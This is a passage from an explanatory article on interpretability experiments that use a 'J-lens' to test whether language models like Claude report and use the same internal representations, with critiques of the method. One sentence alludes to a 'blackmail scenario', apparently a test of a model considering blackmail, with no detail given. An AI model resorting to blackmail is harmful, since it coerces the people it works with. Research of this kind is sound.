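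Dehaene and Naccache think the experiment neatly demonstrates that the same information can pass from automatic to accessible processing on demand. Nanda suggests why the count might be missing from the lens during ordinary writing. If only one part of the network produces information and only one other part reads it, it doesn't have to be stored in a form that the rest of the network shares. A count used only to decide when to break a line would fit that description.

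The model might still have been able to put that count into words. The lens averages over ordinary text, in which people rarely ask how long a line is. An activation that makes the model say "46" only after that question would barely affect the average. Such a count would meet the definition of verbalisable, but the lens would miss it.

The correct answer of 46 doesn't settle this, because the question may have led the model to form a second, reportable count. Researchers could find whatever controls the line breaks and alter it until the model writes longer lines. They could then stop the model at a line break and ask for the line's length. If its answer rose too, the report would depend on the same count as the line breaks.

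Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern with grammar and style. When a model had to predict the next word of a past-tense passage, "past" never appeared in the lens, but it did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. Other passages used British spelling or needed an adjective next. The model's next word fitted in every case, whether or not the lens showed a label for the property. These results extend the finding beyond numbers, but they depend on the lens in the same way.

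### Which part of a concept drives the report?

Another experiment split the representation of a concept in two. The researchers built the representation as in Lindsey's concept injection experiments, then separated the part that up to 16 J-lens directions could reproduce from the rest. The reproducible part typically contained only 6–7% of the variation.

The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped either the J-space part of the item's representation or the remainder for that of another item in the same category, at matched strengths. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%, and in none when the researchers held the relevant J-lens strengths at their original values. Reaching the top five is a generous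 criterion, so 59% is not the rate at which the model named the new item.

Part of the large gap between 59% and 5% comes from the method itself. The J-lens selects directions that make a model more likely to output particular words, so these directions should be better than others at changing the model's output.

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, writing for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI, make a related point. If a method selects directions for their large effects, the directions it selects will have large effects, even if each works through a different mechanism. They still think it was far from obvious that the same directions would also matter for silent reasoning. They accept that models have some representations that are available for both report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these form a unified stream with shared machinery.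 Without such machinery, a model might name a spider and work out how many legs it has through quite separate processes that both happen to use the same "spider" representation.

The splitting experiment measured only report, so it can't show by itself that report and use are separable. Showing that would require the remainder to affect the model's behaviour in some other way, but it had little effect of its own on two-hop answers.

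Nanda's team swapped whole J-lens directions in Qwen 3.6 27B and found a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The replications Nanda describes don't include the language, line-length or ablation experiments, so those results still come from Anthropic's own researchers and models.

### What survives when the J-space is suppressed

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the broadest intervention as "deleting the J-space entirely". That intervention removed only ten J-lens directions at each position, the same removal that nearly eliminated correct two-hop answers. About 25 directions are typically active at once, so a good deal of the J-space may have remained.

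The researchers tried this on 14 tasks. Even when they removed the directions across a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, judging whether a sentence was grammatical, finding the odd one out, and extracting an answer from a passage. It did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at two-hop questions, analogies, simple ciphers, translation, summaries, sonnets and open trivia questions.

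Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning and that simpler processing can go on without it. But the tasks the model could still do also differ in format from the ones it failed. Most of them only require the model to choose from a few options or copy words from the prompt, while the tasks it failed require it to produce the answer itself. People also find recognition easier than recall, but that doesn't mean recognition is automatic. Putting the same trivia questions to the model in both formats would help show whether the format or the kind of processing explains the result.

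School maths problems are a better comparison because both conditions used the same problems. The model's accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered immediately. This fits the idea that text can hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

The researchers also disabled the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that were best at copying J-lens directions from one position to another. This reduced the model's reports of an injected concept from 54% of trials to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce them. In ordinary text, disabling the copying heads changed the model's most likely next word at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. So an intervention can greatly reduce one kind of report while changing few next-word predictions. But predicting ordinary text doesn't require the injected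 concept, so this comparison doesn't show that the model could use a concept it couldn't report.

### Naming France and avoiding it

Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting Jacoby's test, in which people complete a partial word with either the word they have just seen or any other word. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply something without naming it. One sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country the sentence implied or a different one.

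They kept 63 items on which the model did both tasks well, giving the implied word at least 85% probability when asked for it and at most 15% when told to avoid it. They then removed that word's J-lens direction from either the early or late part of the layer range where the lens gives readable results.

Removing "France" from the late layers made the model less likely to say the word, whether it was told to name it or avoid it. Removing it from the early layers barely affected the model's ability to name the word, but the model failed to avoid it about five times as often. Weakening another word from the same category by the same amount had a significantly smaller effect, so general damage doesn't explain the result. Dehaene and Naccache compare the role of the early layers to that of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people suppress a habitual response.

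In Debner and Jacoby's experiment, dividing people's attention also made them worse at avoiding the word. But it made them worse at producing the word on request too, whereas Claude's naming hardly changed.

Gurnee and colleagues don't apply Jacoby's equations, which would give an implausible result here. If the model named France 95% of the time before and after the change, and its failures to avoid France rose from 3% to 15%, conscious perception, *C*, would fall from 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92 to 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. Unconscious influence, *U*, would rise from 0.03/0.08 = 0.38 to 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. Removing part of the representation of France would therefore have doubled its unconscious influence. The equations probably don't suit this task, because Jacoby's participants could give whatever word came to mind if they hadn't seen one, whereas the model had to work out which country the sentence described.

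The experiment also lacks a comparison that was essential in the human version. Debner and Jacoby knew how often people produced a word without having been shown it. A model that has lost the information about which country to avoid might output "France" because France is a common example of a country. To show that the sentence still influenced the model, researchers would need to know how often the model outputs "France" when told to avoid a different country.

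The model could still name France though its direction was gone from the early layers, presumably because later layers formed it again from other information. This complicates the idea that reports come from the J-space, because a concept missing from the lens at one depth may still be reportable.

### Does report ever rise while use falls?

None of these interventions moved report and use in opposite directions.

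| What the researchers changed | Report | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped the name of the language | Gave the new language | Kept writing in the old one |
| Disabled heads that copy J-lens directions | Reported injected concepts much less often | Predicted ordinary text almost as before |
| Removed the implied word, early layers | Named it as before | Failed to avoid it more often |
| Removed the implied word, late layers | Named it less often | Said it less often when told to avoid it |

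The first two rows show simple dissociations, or nearly so, and the third shows the reverse, with report intact and one kind of use impaired. The first and third rows involve different tasks, information and layers, so together they don't establish a double dissociation.

A sceptic can explain the language result by supposing that the model's answer and its writing both depend on the same information. Suppose the swap reduces the strength of "Spanish" from 1 to 0.3 and raises "French" from 0 to 0.7. If the model names whichever language is stronger but can keep writing Spanish as long as "Spanish" is at least 0.2, it will name French and write Spanish. Researchers could test this by gradually strengthening the swap. If the model still wrote good Spanish under a swap several times as strong as the one that changed its answer, this explanation would be much less likely.

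One experiment produced opposite patterns, though only in measurements taken inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a present-tense sentence and told it to imagine the sentence was in the past tense. In tests of this kind, the instruction typically raised the imagined property in the lens by several standard deviations but hardly changed the reading of a probe for that property with its J-space part removed. When the sentence really was in the past tense, the probe's reading rose by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

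Going from the imagined past to the real one therefore lowers the lens reading and raises the probe reading. This resembles a double dissociation, but the lens is a proxy for what the model could report and the probe is a proxy for what it uses, and nobody tested report or use directly on the same sentences. The lens may also have been picking up the instruction, which mentions the past tense, while the probe picked up the sentence. In a related experiment, just mentioning a concept made it show up in the lens almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it.

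Researchers could test this behaviourally with the line-length task by asking a model to keep a silent count of the characters while it continues a passage. If the model then reported the length more accurately but broke its lines less accurately, the same instruction would have had opposite effects on report and use.

### What the lens cannot find

If researchers treat the J-lens as a direct measure, an empty reading rules out reportable information only if the lens detects all of it, which it clearly doesn't. In one set of 126 questions, the unstated middle fact was one to four tokens long, and the J-lens detected longer facts much less often. A second lens, built from the model's activations just before each of about 12,700 common words, detected long and short words about equally well. In the blackmail scenario, it detected "blackmail" where the J-lens detected only "black".

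Butlin and colleagues imagine a "W-space" that contains everything the model can report and reason with. It might distinguish a sheepdog from a dog, or a dog that bites from a dog that somebody bites, and the J-lens would miss these distinctions. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into single digits. Such a model probably still represents twenty-two as a whole, but the J-lens would have no direction for "22". This lack of directions for whole numbers can't fully explain the line-length result, because the lens did find the numbers when the model was asked for them.

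This weakness affects the experiments differently. The claim that line-breaking uses no reportable count rests on the lens detecting no count, so it could be wrong if the lens missed one. The language experiment measures the model's own answer directly and relies on the lens only for the swap. Even so, an imperfect "Spanish" direction may leave some reportable "Spanish" behind, as in the sceptic's example.

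### When is a task automatic?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as an "operational definition" of automatic processing in a language model. Researchers can define the term that way, but they can't then claim to have discovered that automatic tasks bypass the J-space, because that would be true by definition.

The finding is meaningful only if Gurnee and colleagues decide which tasks are automatic before looking at the J-space. They say they chose the language and line-length tasks because the distinction between automatic and non-automatic processing seemed clear there, so in those cases the prediction could have failed. The distinction is harder to apply to the 14 ablation tasks. The model could still find the odd one out after ablation, though people often do this by deliberate comparison. It got worse at open trivia questions, though the researchers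 elsewhere count recalling a single fact as automatic. They acknowledge they can't yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

Psychologists often test whether a skill is automatic by giving people something else to do at the same time. A similar test exists for Claude. When models had to keep a concept in mind while silently solving an arithmetic problem, the answer reached the top of the lens's list in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only silent task. Researchers could test whether line-breaking is automatic, without relying on the lens, by giving a model the same arithmetic while it continues a passage and counting its misplaced line breaks.
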